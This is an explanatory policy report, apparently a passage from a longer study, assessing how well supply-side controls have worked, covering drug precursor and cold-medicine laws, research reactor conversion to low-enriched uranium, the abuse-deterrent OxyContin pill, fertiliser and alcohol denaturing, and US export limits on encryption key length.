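Because the laws took effect on different dates, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, could estimate their effects by comparing the change in each state after its law began with changes elsewhere at the same time. They needed this comparison because the number of laboratories had started falling nationally before most of the laws took effect. They also checked that laboratory numbers had not been falling unusually fast in individual states just before each law.

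The laws reduced the number of laboratories that police discovered by 36 per cent, or about five a month in an average state. The actual number of laboratories may have fallen further, because some police departments used the shops' records to find them. But the price of methamphetamine did not rise, and its purity, if anything, increased slightly. Positive drug tests at work, measured only up to April 2006, did not change either, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about 10 per cent. Hospital tests covered a longer period and also showed no significant change, but that estimate was less precise.

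The small laboratories produced a modest share of the supply. Dobkin and colleagues estimate that the laws reduced production capacity within a state by 26 per cent. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) judged from seizures in 2004 that more than half of the methamphetamine in the country came across the Mexican border. Based on these figures, the laws appear to have removed only about a tenth of the national supply, an amount that larger producers could replace.

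Imports from Mexico seem to have filled the gap. A 2023 study by Freylejer and Orr, included in the review by Giommoni and colleagues, found that the restrictions more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States. In the areas farthest from the border, the Mexican share of the market rose from about 40 per cent to between 60 and 75 per cent. This increase offset 62 to 83 per cent of the price rise that would otherwise have followed.

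The small laboratories also started to recover. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that methamphetamine laboratory incidents fell through 2007 but then rose again. Producers had found new ways to obtain pseudoephedrine, such as sending groups of people to buy it in small amounts, and changed their production methods.

For people with colds, the limit on how much they could buy was probably the smallest problem. Most states allowed 9 grams of pseudoephedrine in 30 days, and an adult taking the usual maximum dose of 240 milligrams every day would need only 7.2 grams. The larger burden was finding an open pharmacy counter, showing identification and, in many states, leaving a name in a register. Many manufacturers also sold cold medicines containing phenylephrine, which shops could keep on open shelves, but in 2023 expert advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration concluded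 that it does not relieve a blocked nose when taken by mouth. Dobkin and colleagues did not estimate these burdens on patients, so their study does not show whether the laws were worthwhile.

Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription, which for many patients meant paying to see a doctor. Mississippi's 2010 law cut the number of small laboratories substantially, by 77 per cent in one estimate. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found no effect on the price of methamphetamine and expected little effect on its use. Oregon's 2006 law had no measurable effect on the number of laboratories, perhaps because earlier restrictions had left few.

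The case for these laws therefore depends on which harm they were meant to prevent. Small laboratories catch fire and leave toxic waste in homes, so closing them is valuable even if nobody uses less methamphetamine. That benefit justifies a limit that few patients reach. A prescription rule is harder to defend, particularly in a state where few laboratories remain. Neither kind of law did much to reduce drug use, and both inconvenienced people with colds.

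### Why some shortages last longer

Giommoni and colleagues examined 37 controls and enforcement actions and judged 14 of them effective. These were five of the ten aimed at wholesale trade, both closures of companies that had supplied drug makers, and seven of the 25 aimed at retail sales. The retail figure may be too high, because they counted the American cold medicine laws as effective for reducing the number of laboratories.

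The table compares some of the best-documented cases, using figures from the studies above and from the review by Giommoni and colleagues.

| Control | Main effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| US law on bulk chemicals, 1989 | Heroin price up 93%, cocaine price up 36% | 2–5 years for heroin, 1–2 years for cocaine |
| US closures of precursor suppliers, 1995 | Methamphetamine price tripled, hospital admissions down 50% | 4 months for price, about 18 months for admissions |
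| US limits on cold medicines, 2004–06 | Laboratories down 36%, no detectable fall in use | Laboratory incidents rose again after 2007 |
| US rule on sodium permanganate, 2006 | Cocaine use in the past year down 32% | Little or none after 8 years |
| Closure of a Mexican pharmaceutical company, 2007 | US methamphetamine use in the past year down 35% | Partial by 2013 |

Substitution means moving to an uncontrolled input, method or supplier after a rule restricts the original. Methamphetamine producers can switch all three fairly easily because they can use different starting materials and set up almost anywhere. Heroin and cocaine producers have fewer alternative chemicals and find it harder to move. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that this difference is why the shortages of heroin and cocaine generally lasted longer.

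The 2006 cocaine result needs the most caution. Sodium permanganate is a direct substitute for potassium permanganate, which was already controlled, and American exports of it had surged shortly before the new rule. Controlling the substitute might have caused a shortage, but a fall of almost a third in cocaine use is an extraordinary effect for one rule. Giommoni and colleagues suggest checking whether other countries that import South American cocaine had a similar fall. Midgette and Reuter (2024) attribute the long decline in American cocaine use to falling demand, perhaps because methamphetamine became cheaper, and note that Andean cocaine production has grown substantially over the past decade. Most of that growth came after the 2006 rule, so it does not rule out an early shortage, but it makes a lasting one less likely.

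A control can also fail because a neighbouring country still sells the ingredient. The Czech Republic tightened its rules on cold medicines in 2009, but arrests and poisonings linked to methamphetamine did not fall. Petruželka and Barták suggest that more organised groups took over the trade and bought medicines in nearby countries with looser rules.

Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine used to make methamphetamine, in stages from 2005 and banned it in 2008. Admissions for methamphetamine treatment in Mexico fell by 15 per cent after the ban, which had no measurable effect in the United States. Mexican admissions had already fallen by 56 per cent after the closure of one Mexican company in 2007, which did not take the medicine away from every patient in the country.

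Mexican producers then relied increasingly on a different starting material, P2P. By 2024, according to Midgette and Reuter, methamphetamine in the United States was cheaper and more potent than in the early 1990s. Regulators had kept tightening restrictions on pseudoephedrine, but producers no longer depended on it.

A rule can be useful even if it has no visible effect. In 2005 the United States extended its controls on acetic anhydride to mixtures that contain it, and the heroin market did not change. Heroin producers probably weren't using mixtures at the time. The rule may still have kept them from switching to mixtures later, but that would not show up in a study of prices.

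### Fentanyl and designer precursors

Fentanyl makers have adapted to controls on both the drug and its ingredients. In 2016 and 2017 China was the source of 97 per cent of the high-purity fentanyl that American officials seized from shipments to the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In 2019 China controlled fentanyl and related drugs as a class. Officials have since found almost none entering the United States directly from China.

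The class control closed one route, but Mexican producers took over much of the manufacturing, using precursors from abroad. In *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026), the University of Virginia's NSDPI describes the Chinese, Mexican and American parts of the trade as a single supply chain that adapts to pressure.

Governments have added seven fentanyl precursors to Table I in three rounds: NPP and ANPP in 2017; norfentanyl, 4-AP and 1-boc-4-AP in 2022; and 4-piperidone and 1-boc-4-piperidone in 2024. Between rounds, producers who lost access to one group of chemicals started to use others, including some from earlier in the manufacturing process.

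Some of the replacements are "designer precursors", chemicals that suppliers create to fall outside the lists. Giommoni and colleagues cite alpha-phenylacetoacetonitrile, an alternative to P2P. The INCB says that several of the precursors it has recommended for control, including 1-boc-4-AP, have no known legitimate use.

Pseudoephedrine is hard to ban because millions of people use it lawfully. A designer precursor with no lawful users would be easy to ban with little disruption to legitimate activity, but regulators first have to know that it exists. A list of controlled chemicals can make harmful uses easier to separate from beneficial ones by pushing drug producers from ordinary industrial chemicals to designer precursors, but the list will always be slightly out of date.

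The formal process for controlling a chemical is slow compared with the market. In 1995, the price of methamphetamine took only four months to recover. Under the formal process, somebody has to propose a chemical, the INCB has to assess it, and the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs has to vote, normally at its annual meeting in March. The decision takes full effect only 180 days after the UN notifies governments. The controls on fentanyl precursors that the commission approved in March 2024 took effect that December.

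Regulators can save time by listing a family of chemicals together. In 2024 the commission added two series of closely related designer precursors for amphetamine-type drugs, 16 substances in all. The UN Information Service called this the first decision of its kind. Listing these families is unlikely to burden lawful trade if only illegal drug makers use the chemicals, but listing a family with many industrial uses would disrupt trade much more. Suppliers can also move to another family, as with the chemical weapons schedules.

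Drug makers can still choose from many unlisted chemicals. INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture*, its precursors report for 2024, covers 147 chemicals that governments had reported in more than 500 incidents. Fewer than 15 per cent of these chemicals were under international control. This figure counts types of chemical, not amounts, so it does not mean that unlisted chemicals make up most of the supply. But because so many types are unlisted, the INCB depends heavily on the watch list and on companies that report suspicious orders.

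National governments can act faster than the UN and use different criteria to decide what to restrict. In July 2025 the United States permanently placed fentanyl-related drugs as a class in its strictest legal category, though the law doesn't cover their precursors. In November 2025 China began requiring licences for exports of 13 drug-making chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico. Because the rule depends on the destination as well as the chemical, it spares lawful buyers in most of the world. A trafficker could try to get round it by ordering through a company in another country.

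It is too early to know how well these measures will work. Giommoni and colleagues found no study of fentanyl precursor controls that met their standards, and most of their evidence concerns methamphetamine in the United States before 2010. The lesson of 1995 may not apply to fentanyl, because regulators then had only a few factories to watch, whereas a fentanyl producer can choose between several ingredients, including some that no regulator has yet listed.

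## Can civilian technologies be redesigned to make misuse harder?

Designers can sometimes change a technology so that misusing it takes more time, money or skill. Engineers have developed reactor fuel that a thief could not easily turn into a bomb, a drug company has made its pills hard to crush, and AI developers have tried leaving dangerous material out of their models' training data. This approach differs from listing chemicals or limiting enrichment, where regulators have to work with materials as they are.

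For a redesign to succeed, the product must still do its useful job, or lawful users will resist the change. The change must also be hard to undo for the people most likely to try, and those people must lack an easy substitute. The replacement of highly enriched uranium (HEU) in research reactors has come closest to meeting these three conditions, although it is still unfinished after almost 50 years.

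### Research reactors without weapon-grade fuel

In 1978 the United States started a programme to convert research reactors, many of which ran on weapon-grade fuel, to low-enriched uranium (LEU). The target was the old 20 per cent limit on enrichment, a compromise between making misuse harder and preserving reactor performance.

A research reactor needs a lot of uranium-235 in a small core to produce a dense stream of neutrons. Replacing fuel enriched to 93 per cent with fuel enriched to 19.75 per cent takes 4.7 times as much uranium to supply the same uranium-235. The added uranium-238 also absorbs some neutrons, and Hafstad estimated that offsetting this takes 20 to 25 per cent more uranium-235. Designers therefore have to fit nearly six times as much uranium into the same space.

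They did this by making the fuel denser. Most of these reactors use thin plates in which particles of a uranium compound are scattered through aluminium. The National Academies' *Progress, Challenges, and Opportunities for Converting U.S. and Russian Research Reactors* (2012) lists three LEU fuels of this type, with 2.3, 3.2 and 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre. These fuels were dense enough for most reactors but not for the most powerful. For those, engineers are developing a solid metal fuel of about 90 per cent uranium and 10 per cent molybdenum, which holds roughly 15 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre.

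By December 2025, the programme had converted 111 reactors or confirmed their shutdown, according to NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025). That total probably includes five medical isotope plants, because an earlier total of 109, in NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors*, consisted of 104 reactors and those five plants. The agency also seems to have counted one Japanese facility twice, because it converted the facility's cores in two stages.

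Shutdowns account for a large share of the civilian research reactors that stopped using highly enriched uranium (HEU). The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) counted 18 conversions and 6 shutdowns from 2004 to 2008, but 9 conversions and 17 shutdowns from 2009 to 2014. Very few of the reactors that shut down did so because of the effort to remove HEU. Most were obsolete, too expensive or no longer needed.

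The programme also counts a reactor as converted once operators have loaded a single LEU fuel assembly, even if the rest of the core is still HEU. The University of Michigan's reactor, the first American conversion, was counted as converted in 1981, but it took three years to convert fully, and its used HEU stayed on campus until October 1987. HEU left at a site can still be stolen after the reactor counts as converted, so the National Academies recommended that the programme also report how much HEU remained at reactor sites.

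Removing the old fuel was therefore as important as replacing it. The United States offered to take back fuel it had supplied, partly to encourage operators to convert. By the end of 2014 it had recovered 1,264 kilograms of its own HEU and helped return 2,121 kilograms of Russian HEU to Russia.

### The cost of conversion and the reactors that remain

Operators have mostly kept the functions they cared about. The NNSA says that the dense uranium-molybdenum fuel can match performance that previously required HEU. But the extra uranium-238 still absorbs neutrons, so some operators have to compensate. The University of Missouri, for example, has planned to raise its reactor's power from 10 to 12 megawatts when it converts.

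The larger drawback has been delay. In 2009 the programme aimed to have the solid uranium-molybdenum fuel ready for approval by 2011 and finish all conversions by 2018. After some fuel failed in tests and manufacturing proved difficult, it moved those dates to 2022 and 2035. It had also added reactors to its list for conversion. The National Academies considered even the later timetable optimistic. In May 2025 an American manufacturer was still finishing experimental fuel elements, according to the US government laboratory PNNL (2025).

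Germany's FRM II, one of the world's strongest neutron sources, still runs on HEU. In November 2026, Framatome announced that it had made the first full-size plates for the reactor's new fuel from depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium. World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026) reports that tests of enriched plates in a reactor are due in 2028. France's high-flux reactor at Grenoble and five high-performance American reactors are also waiting for new fuel. Despite their small number, these reactors matter because a few sites account for most of the HEU that research reactors use each year.

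In Russia the main obstacle is political. By 2014 Russia had converted one reactor at home, and joint studies with American scientists had shown that most of the others could be converted. Relations with the United States then deteriorated, and the two countries put plans to convert four more reactors on hold.

Medical isotopes show what the programme can achieve when there are only a few producers. Hospitals use technetium-99m to diagnose heart disease and cancer, in more than 40,000 procedures a day in the United States. It comes from molybdenum-99, which producers traditionally made by irradiating small pieces of HEU, called targets. The main South African producer switched to LEU targets in 2017, the Dutch one in 2018 and the Belgian one in March 2023. Australia's producer had always used LEU. NNSA (2023) announced that all the major producers had given up HEU targets.

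The switch took money, new processing equipment and approval from both nuclear and medical regulators. The United States did not want to cut off patients in the meantime, so it kept shipping HEU to producers while helping them convert, as Physics Today's *DOE medical isotope campaign nears completion* describes. In December 2021 it certified that enough molybdenum-99 was being made without HEU to supply American patients, which triggered a ban on HEU exports for isotope production. Because the alternative was already available, the ban put little burden on lawful users.

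Belgium's BR2, one of the reactors that irradiate the new targets, still runs on weapon-grade fuel. It produces about a quarter of the world's molybdenum-99. Its fuel is uranium from the United States enriched to 93 per cent, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Belgian BR2 reactor prepares conversion to LEU fuel* (2026). *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel* (gHale, 2026) reports that the operator has applied to switch to low-enriched uranium (LEU) and hopes for approval in 2027. The conversion had already taken American specialists a decade of work, partly because the operator rearranges the core for different users and the new fuel has to be safe in every arrangement.

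Converting reactors to low-enriched uranium fuel protects much better against thieves than against governments. A thief who stole the fuel would normally need an enrichment plant to make a bomb, but a country that already had a plant would find 89 per cent of the enrichment work done.

Conversion can even create a new difficulty, as it did in Iran. The United States supplied Tehran's research reactor with weapon-grade fuel in the 1960s, and Argentina later helped to convert it to fuel enriched to just under 20 per cent. In 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to that level, saying that the reactor needed fuel. The reactor no longer needed weapon-grade uranium, but it still gave Iran a civilian reason to do most of the enrichment work that weapon-grade uranium requires.

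### Reactors described as proliferation-resistant

Some designers have claimed that entire reactors and fuel cycles, the steps that take uranium from the mine to the waste store, can be made harder to misuse. In 2006, for example, the US government proposed a Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, which would recycle used fuel without ever producing pure plutonium. Plutonium mixed with uranium or more radioactive elements is bulkier and sometimes more dangerous to handle, so it is harder to steal and use.

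Expert reviews have found that such measures do much less to stop a government. The international study that endorsed the 20 per cent limit in 1980 also concluded that technical measures could greatly reduce the risk of theft but had only a limited effect on proliferation by states. In 2009 Robert Bari and colleagues, mostly from American national laboratories, compared several new recycling methods with the standard one, which separates pure plutonium. They found that the new methods reduced the risk only modestly, and mostly the risk from groups other than governments. A state that runs a recycling plant already has trained chemists, shielded equipment and control of the building, so the extra work would delay a bomb but not prevent one.

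Sealed reactor cores have similar limits. A core that runs for years without refuelling offers fewer chances to remove fuel, which also makes inspection easier. But many such designs need uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent, which would give a state that seized the fuel a head start on producing weapons-grade uranium. "Proliferation-resistant" is a reasonable description if it means that misuse takes longer or is easier to detect, but misleading if it suggests that the reactor would be safe without inspections.

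The redesign of Iran's reactor at Arak was more modest and better supported. Iran was building a 40-megawatt reactor that would use natural uranium and heavy water, a form of water that absorbs very few neutrons. Iran said the reactor was for research and medical isotopes. But uranium-238 turns into plutonium when it absorbs neutrons, and outside experts estimated that the reactor could produce about 9 kilograms of plutonium a year, more than one significant quantity.

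Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to rebuild Arak as a reactor of no more than 20 megawatts, using uranium enriched to at most 3.67 per cent. At lower power, fewer atoms split and fewer neutrons are available to make plutonium. Enriched fuel also allows a smaller core, which contains less of the uranium-238 that turns into plutonium but still provides useful neutrons. Experts expected the new design to make roughly a kilogram of plutonium a year, so a significant quantity would take about eight years to accumulate instead of less than one. Plutonium made in normal operation would also be less suitable for weapons.

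The negotiators added other safeguards to the new design. Iran promised to send the reactor's used fuel abroad and not to separate plutonium for 15 years, and inspectors could check both promises. In January 2016 Iran removed the original core vessel and filled it with concrete, which made a return to the old design slower and more visible, though not impossible. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran's nuclear chief said Iran had secretly bought spare parts for the original core.

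The new design was never tested in operation because Israel bombed the reactor in June 2025, before Iran had finished it. Even so, Arak is a good model for redesigning a technology to make misuse by a state harder. The new core would have kept most of the civilian function and given inspectors years to notice a problem. But this protection depended on a political agreement lasting.

### A pill that was harder to crush

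The redesign of OxyContin shows what can happen when a product becomes harder to misuse but people have alternatives. Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin, a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone, in 1996. Each pill released a large dose over 12 hours, but people who crushed it got the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the company stopped shipping the original pill and supplied only a version that was hard to crush or dissolve.

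The change placed little burden on patients who swallowed the pill whole, because the new version relieved pain as before. The change was also hard to avoid, since Purdue was the only legal manufacturer. By December 2011 the old version made up 0.6 per cent of OxyContin prescriptions. Between 2010 and 2014, the share of Americans who reported misusing OxyContin fell by about 40 per cent.

Over the same years, deaths involving heroin more than tripled, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, investigated whether the new pill was responsible. It had replaced the old one everywhere at once, so they could not compare places with and without it. Instead, they compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been from 2004 to 2009, when it ranged from 0.26 per cent of people aged 12 and over in Illinois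 to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island. If the new pill pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in the states where misuse of the old one had been most common.

Before 2010, a state's rate of OxyContin misuse had almost no relationship with its heroin deaths. From 2011, heroin deaths rose more in states where misuse had been higher. By 2013, a state whose earlier misuse rate was one percentage point higher had 2.2 to 3.6 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people than it would otherwise have had, depending on which other factors Alpert and colleagues took into account. One percentage point is a large gap, wider than the one between Illinois and Rhode Island. Between typical states, the difference was 0.5 to 0.8 deaths per 100,000.

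States were also closing corrupt pain clinics and monitoring prescriptions in these years. But those policies affected all prescription painkillers, and misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths. The result also held when Florida was excluded, which had an especially large crackdown on clinics.

Alpert and colleagues calculated that the new pill might explain as much as 80 per cent of the national rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. This figure is less certain than the comparison between states, because it depends on the assumption that the same relationship accounts for the national change. Some people had already moved to heroin before 2010, according to research cited in *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids*, and heroin deaths had begun to rise slightly in 2007. But an earlier trend does not explain why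 deaths suddenly rose faster after the pill changed, or why they did so mainly in states with more OxyContin misuse.

Total overdose deaths did not change measurably up to 2013, apparently because a fall in deaths from prescription opioids offset some of the rise in deaths from heroin. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2020) extended the comparison to 2017, when much of the illegal supply contained fentanyl, and found worse results. The table shows the estimated extra deaths in a state with a misuse rate one standard deviation (roughly a quarter of a percentage point) higher. The categories overlap because many people who die of an overdose have taken several drugs.

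| Deaths involving | Year | Extra deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Heroin | 2013 | 0.5–0.8 |
| Fentanyl and other synthetic opioids | 2017 | 4.5 |
| Cocaine | 2017 | 1.3 |
| Any drug | 2017 | 4.7 |

Powell and Pacula argue that the new pill enlarged the market for illegal opioids and that sellers then used fentanyl as a cheap way to supply it. Almost all the extra cocaine deaths also involved synthetic opioids, which fits this account. They also checked whether making the pill harder to abuse led fewer people into addiction over time, but first-time admissions for opioid treatment did not fall.

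The fentanyl estimates deserve more caution than the heroin ones. Fentanyl spread first in eastern states, where dealers could easily mix it into the powdered heroin sold there. Some of those states also had high rates of OxyContin misuse, so part of the later difference between states may reflect fentanyl's earlier arrival in the east rather than OxyContin's reformulation.

In 2020, expert advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that the redesigned OxyContin pill seemed to have reduced snorting and injecting, but they saw no clear evidence that it had reduced overall opioid abuse or overdoses. The Los Angeles Times article *Revamped OxyContin hasn’t curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say* (2020) notes that most people with an opioid addiction swallowed the pills, which the redesign did not prevent. Pills designed to deter abuse also made up only 2 per cent of American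 opioid prescriptions, so even people who never bought heroin could switch to another painkiller.

The timing probably made matters worse. By 2010 many people were already dependent on the original pill, and removing it did not end their dependence. A hard-to-crush pill in 1996 might have prevented some of them from becoming dependent, without leaving anyone in search of a replacement. Some OxyContin users switched to other drugs because they faced withdrawal, whereas illicit drug makers who lose one precursor switch to another for money.

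### Weaker fertiliser and poisoned alcohol

Ammonium nitrate is a cheap fertiliser that bomb-makers can also use as an explosive. Mixing it with limestone makes it a weaker explosive, but it still works as a fertiliser. Northern Ireland restricted the stronger fertiliser in the early 1970s, leaving farmers with the diluted kind.

Police recorded 1,382 explosions there in 1972, 978 in 1973 and 399 in 1975, before the number rose to 766 in 1976. These figures cannot show how much the fertiliser rule contributed to the fall, because the British army moved into areas controlled by the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in 1972 and the IRA observed a ceasefire for much of 1975. The IRA also adapted to the rule, and its fertiliser bombs devastated parts of the City of London in 1992 and 1993.

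In Afghanistan, insurgents made many of their roadside bombs from diluted fertiliser produced in Pakistan. The Afghan government banned ammonium nitrate fertilisers in early 2010. The American military counted 15,225 homemade bombs found or detonated that year and 16,554 in 2011. There is no sign that attacks fell, but the increase does not prove that the ban had no effect, because the United States had sent more troops, which may have led to more attacks and more discoveries. By 2013 American officials were reporting a shift to a different industrial chemical.

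A less explosive fertiliser may still stop an amateur who lacks the skill or patience to adapt, though the statistics of a war would barely reflect such cases. It is a poor defence against an organisation with workshops, experienced bomb-makers and years to experiment. In 2013 Sandia National Laboratories in the United States announced a fertiliser formula that it said would not detonate when mixed with fuel. Laboratory tests are useful, but they cannot show whether insurgents would have found another explosive.

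The redesign of industrial alcohol was harsher. From 1906, American manufacturers could avoid the tax on drinking alcohol if they "denatured" their product by adding chemicals that made it undrinkable. Factories could still use it in paints, solvents and medicines. When Prohibition banned alcoholic drinks in 1920, bootleggers began stealing industrial alcohol in large quantities and hired chemists to remove the added chemicals.

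The government responded by requiring more poisonous additives, especially methanol, which can blind or kill. The bootleggers' chemists could often make the alcohol drinkable enough to sell, but not safe. In *The Chemist's War* (2010), the journalist Deborah Blum reports that poisonous alcohol killed about 400 people in New York City in 1926 and about 700 the next year. Some of them had drunk other toxic mixtures that bootleggers sold, rather than denatured alcohol.

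Denaturing preserved the industrial use of alcohol, just as the new low-enriched uranium (LEU) fuels preserved the use of research reactors. But while a thief cannot make a bomb from LEU fuel, people could still drink denatured alcohol, and the methanol in it poisoned them. The bootlegger kept the money, and the harm fell on the customer, who often could not tell what was in the bottle. Charles Norris, New York's chief medical examiner, held the government morally responsible for the deaths because officials knew that people were drinking the alcohol and kept poisoning it.

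## Why did key-length limits on exported encryption fail?

For most of the 1990s the United States limited the key length of exported encryption products so that its intelligence agencies could still read foreign messages. Unlike diluted fertiliser, which still feeds crops, encryption with a short key protects nobody well, so honest customers had good reason to look for something stronger. Foreign companies and free software could increasingly supply it, and in 2000 the government largely gave up the limit.

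### How long it takes to find a key

An encryption program scrambles a message using a key, which is a string of bits (ones and zeros). If the program has no flaws, an attacker without the key can only try possible keys until one produces a readable message, which is called a brute-force search. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has 2^40 possibilities, or about 1.1 trillion.

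In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (1998), an American digital rights group, described a machine it had built to search for 56-bit keys. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 and businesses around the world used, had keys of this length. The machine tested about 92.6 billion keys a second, so it would take about nine days to try all 2^56 (about 72 million billion) possible keys.

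A 40-bit key is 16 bits shorter than a 56-bit one, so the same machine would finish the search 2^16, or 65,536, times faster, in about 12 seconds. A 128-bit key is 72 bits longer than a 56-bit one, so the search would take 2^72 times nine days.

| Key length (bits) | Time for the 1998 machine to try every key |
|---|---|
| 40 | 12 seconds |
| 56 | 9 days |
| 64 | 6 years |
| 75 | 13,000 years |
| 90 | 420 million years |
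| 128 | 116 billion billion years |

*Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) points out that a computer typically does little more work with a 128-bit key than with a 40-bit one. The person encrypting the message hardly notices the difference, so customers had almost nothing to gain from a short key. Companies sold products with short keys mainly because of the export rules.

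### From 40 bits to no limit

The US government classed encryption as a munition, and until 1983 every export needed an individual licence from the State Department. Altman and McGlone's *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls* explains that the department decided what to control by relying almost entirely on the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

In 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, an industry group, that companies could export mass-market software fairly freely if it used one of two approved ciphers with a 40-bit key. In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the National Research Council said it could find no specific analysis behind the 40-bit figure and thought it was probably a political compromise. The 20 per cent limit on uranium enrichment was also a compromise, but research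 reactors still worked well with fuel enriched to less than that.

Some exemptions depended on use instead of key length. Companies could export encryption of any strength for bank transactions, and products that only checked passwords or detected tampering faced lighter rules. This spared some valuable lawful uses, but the boundary became harder to draw as shops and customers began sending payment details over the internet.

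In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. For the next two years companies could export 56-bit products if they submitted a plan to develop "key recovery", in which a third party keeps a spare key that the authorities can obtain. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption*. The government was offering looser export limits in exchange for access to keys.

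At the end of 1998 it dropped the demand for a plan, and let banks, health organisations and online merchants in 46 countries buy 128-bit products. That December the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed to stop controlling keys of 56 bits or less. They also set a 64-bit threshold for mass-market products, which tightened controls because members had previously been free to export mass-market software with keys of any length. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) calls this tightening essential to close a loophole.

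The American limit lasted about another year. In September 1999 the government announced that companies could export most products with keys of any length after a one-time technical review, and it published the rules in January 2000.

### How weak the permitted keys were

A 40-bit key was already too weak in 1995. That summer Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, recovered the key protecting a test order sent to the web browser company Netscape. His search took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

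Blaze and colleagues estimated how quickly an attacker could find a key with more suitable equipment. The table gives their estimated average times, based on 1995 equipment prices.

| Attacker's equipment | 40-bit key | 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 of off-the-shelf chips | 12 minutes | 1.5 years |
| $300,000 of off-the-shelf chips | 24 seconds | 19 days |
| $300,000 of custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
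| $10 million of custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |

In 1996, "Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security" recommended keys of at least 75 bits to protect against well-funded attackers, and 90 bits for information that had to stay secret for 20 years.

In June 1997 the NSA's deputy director told Congress that a $3 million Cray supercomputer would take 7,000 years to find a 64-bit key. That estimate may have been right for a Cray, but a serious attacker would not have used one. The same money would have bought 14 copies of the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine, which together could have tried every 64-bit key in about five months.

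The foundation built its machine to answer such claims. The project's budget was about $210,000, including $80,000 for design and testing, and in July 1998 the machine found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The search was lucky to end after only a quarter of the possible keys, since an average search would have taken four and a half days. The machine was also more than 20 times slower than Blaze and colleagues' figures suggest for that budget. But fewer than ten people built it, all part-time, so a government or a large criminal organisation could presumably have built a better one.

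The export limit weakened encryption inside the United States too, although no law restricted its use there. Netscape sold a 128-bit browser in American shops, but the version on its website used 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it. Far more Americans used the downloadable version. The National Research Council also describes a break-in at a multinational company's customer support office in China, where intruders apparently copied files. Encryption would have reduced the damage, but the export rules had made it hard to install because a Chinese company owned the site.

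Officials rarely refused a licence outright, denying only 20 of 1,749 applications in the 1999 fiscal year. That figure is a poor measure of the burden on lawful users, because a company that expected a refusal could weaken its product instead of applying.

### Why the limit could not hold

A key protects honest and criminal users equally, so a limit on its length can at best stop attackers with small budgets while letting those with large budgets through. In 1995, a thief with $10,000 of equipment would have needed a year and a half to find a 56-bit key, while an agency with a $300 million machine could have found it in 12 seconds. But a foreign intelligence service with the same budget could have found it just as quickly.

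Faster computers then made each limit weaker. Blaze and colleagues assumed that the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months. On that assumption, a key needs one more bit every 18 months to stay equally hard to find, so any fixed limit weakens over time, as do the compute thresholds in AI rules. Raising the limit from 40 to 56 bits offset 24 years of growth in computing power at that rate, but it came just as 56-bit keys were becoming breakable. Richard Clayton of Cambridge University lists public searches for 56-bit keys that took about 90 days in 1997 and 39 days in early 1998. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (1999) reports that its machine and a worldwide network of computers together found one in less than 23 hours in January 1999.

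Software was also much harder to stop at a border than uranium. A disk containing an encryption program looks like any other disk, and once one copy is abroad, it can be duplicated thousands of times. In the early 1990s Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free encryption program. He said he would share it only with fellow Americans, but it soon spread around the world. Customs officials began investigating in 1993, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1996.

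The rules even treated the same information differently on paper and on disk. Jarvis and Martin recount in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that in 1994 Phil Karn asked to export a disk containing source code printed in the book *Applied Cryptography*. The State Department classed the disk as a defence article, although more than 1,500 copies of the book had already sold overseas.

Foreign companies sold the strong encryption that American companies could not export. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers stronger than DES. One German company, Brokat, took half of the European internet banking market after offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers.

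The survey counted products but did not measure how many people used them, and Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of it. The National Research Council had earlier read the brochures and manuals of some foreign products and found serious weaknesses. One British product accepted keys as short as one character. But the council had no reason to believe that comparable American products were any better. Foreign competition also mattered little legally, because Clinton's 1996 order let officials restrict exports even when buyers could get similar products elsewhere.

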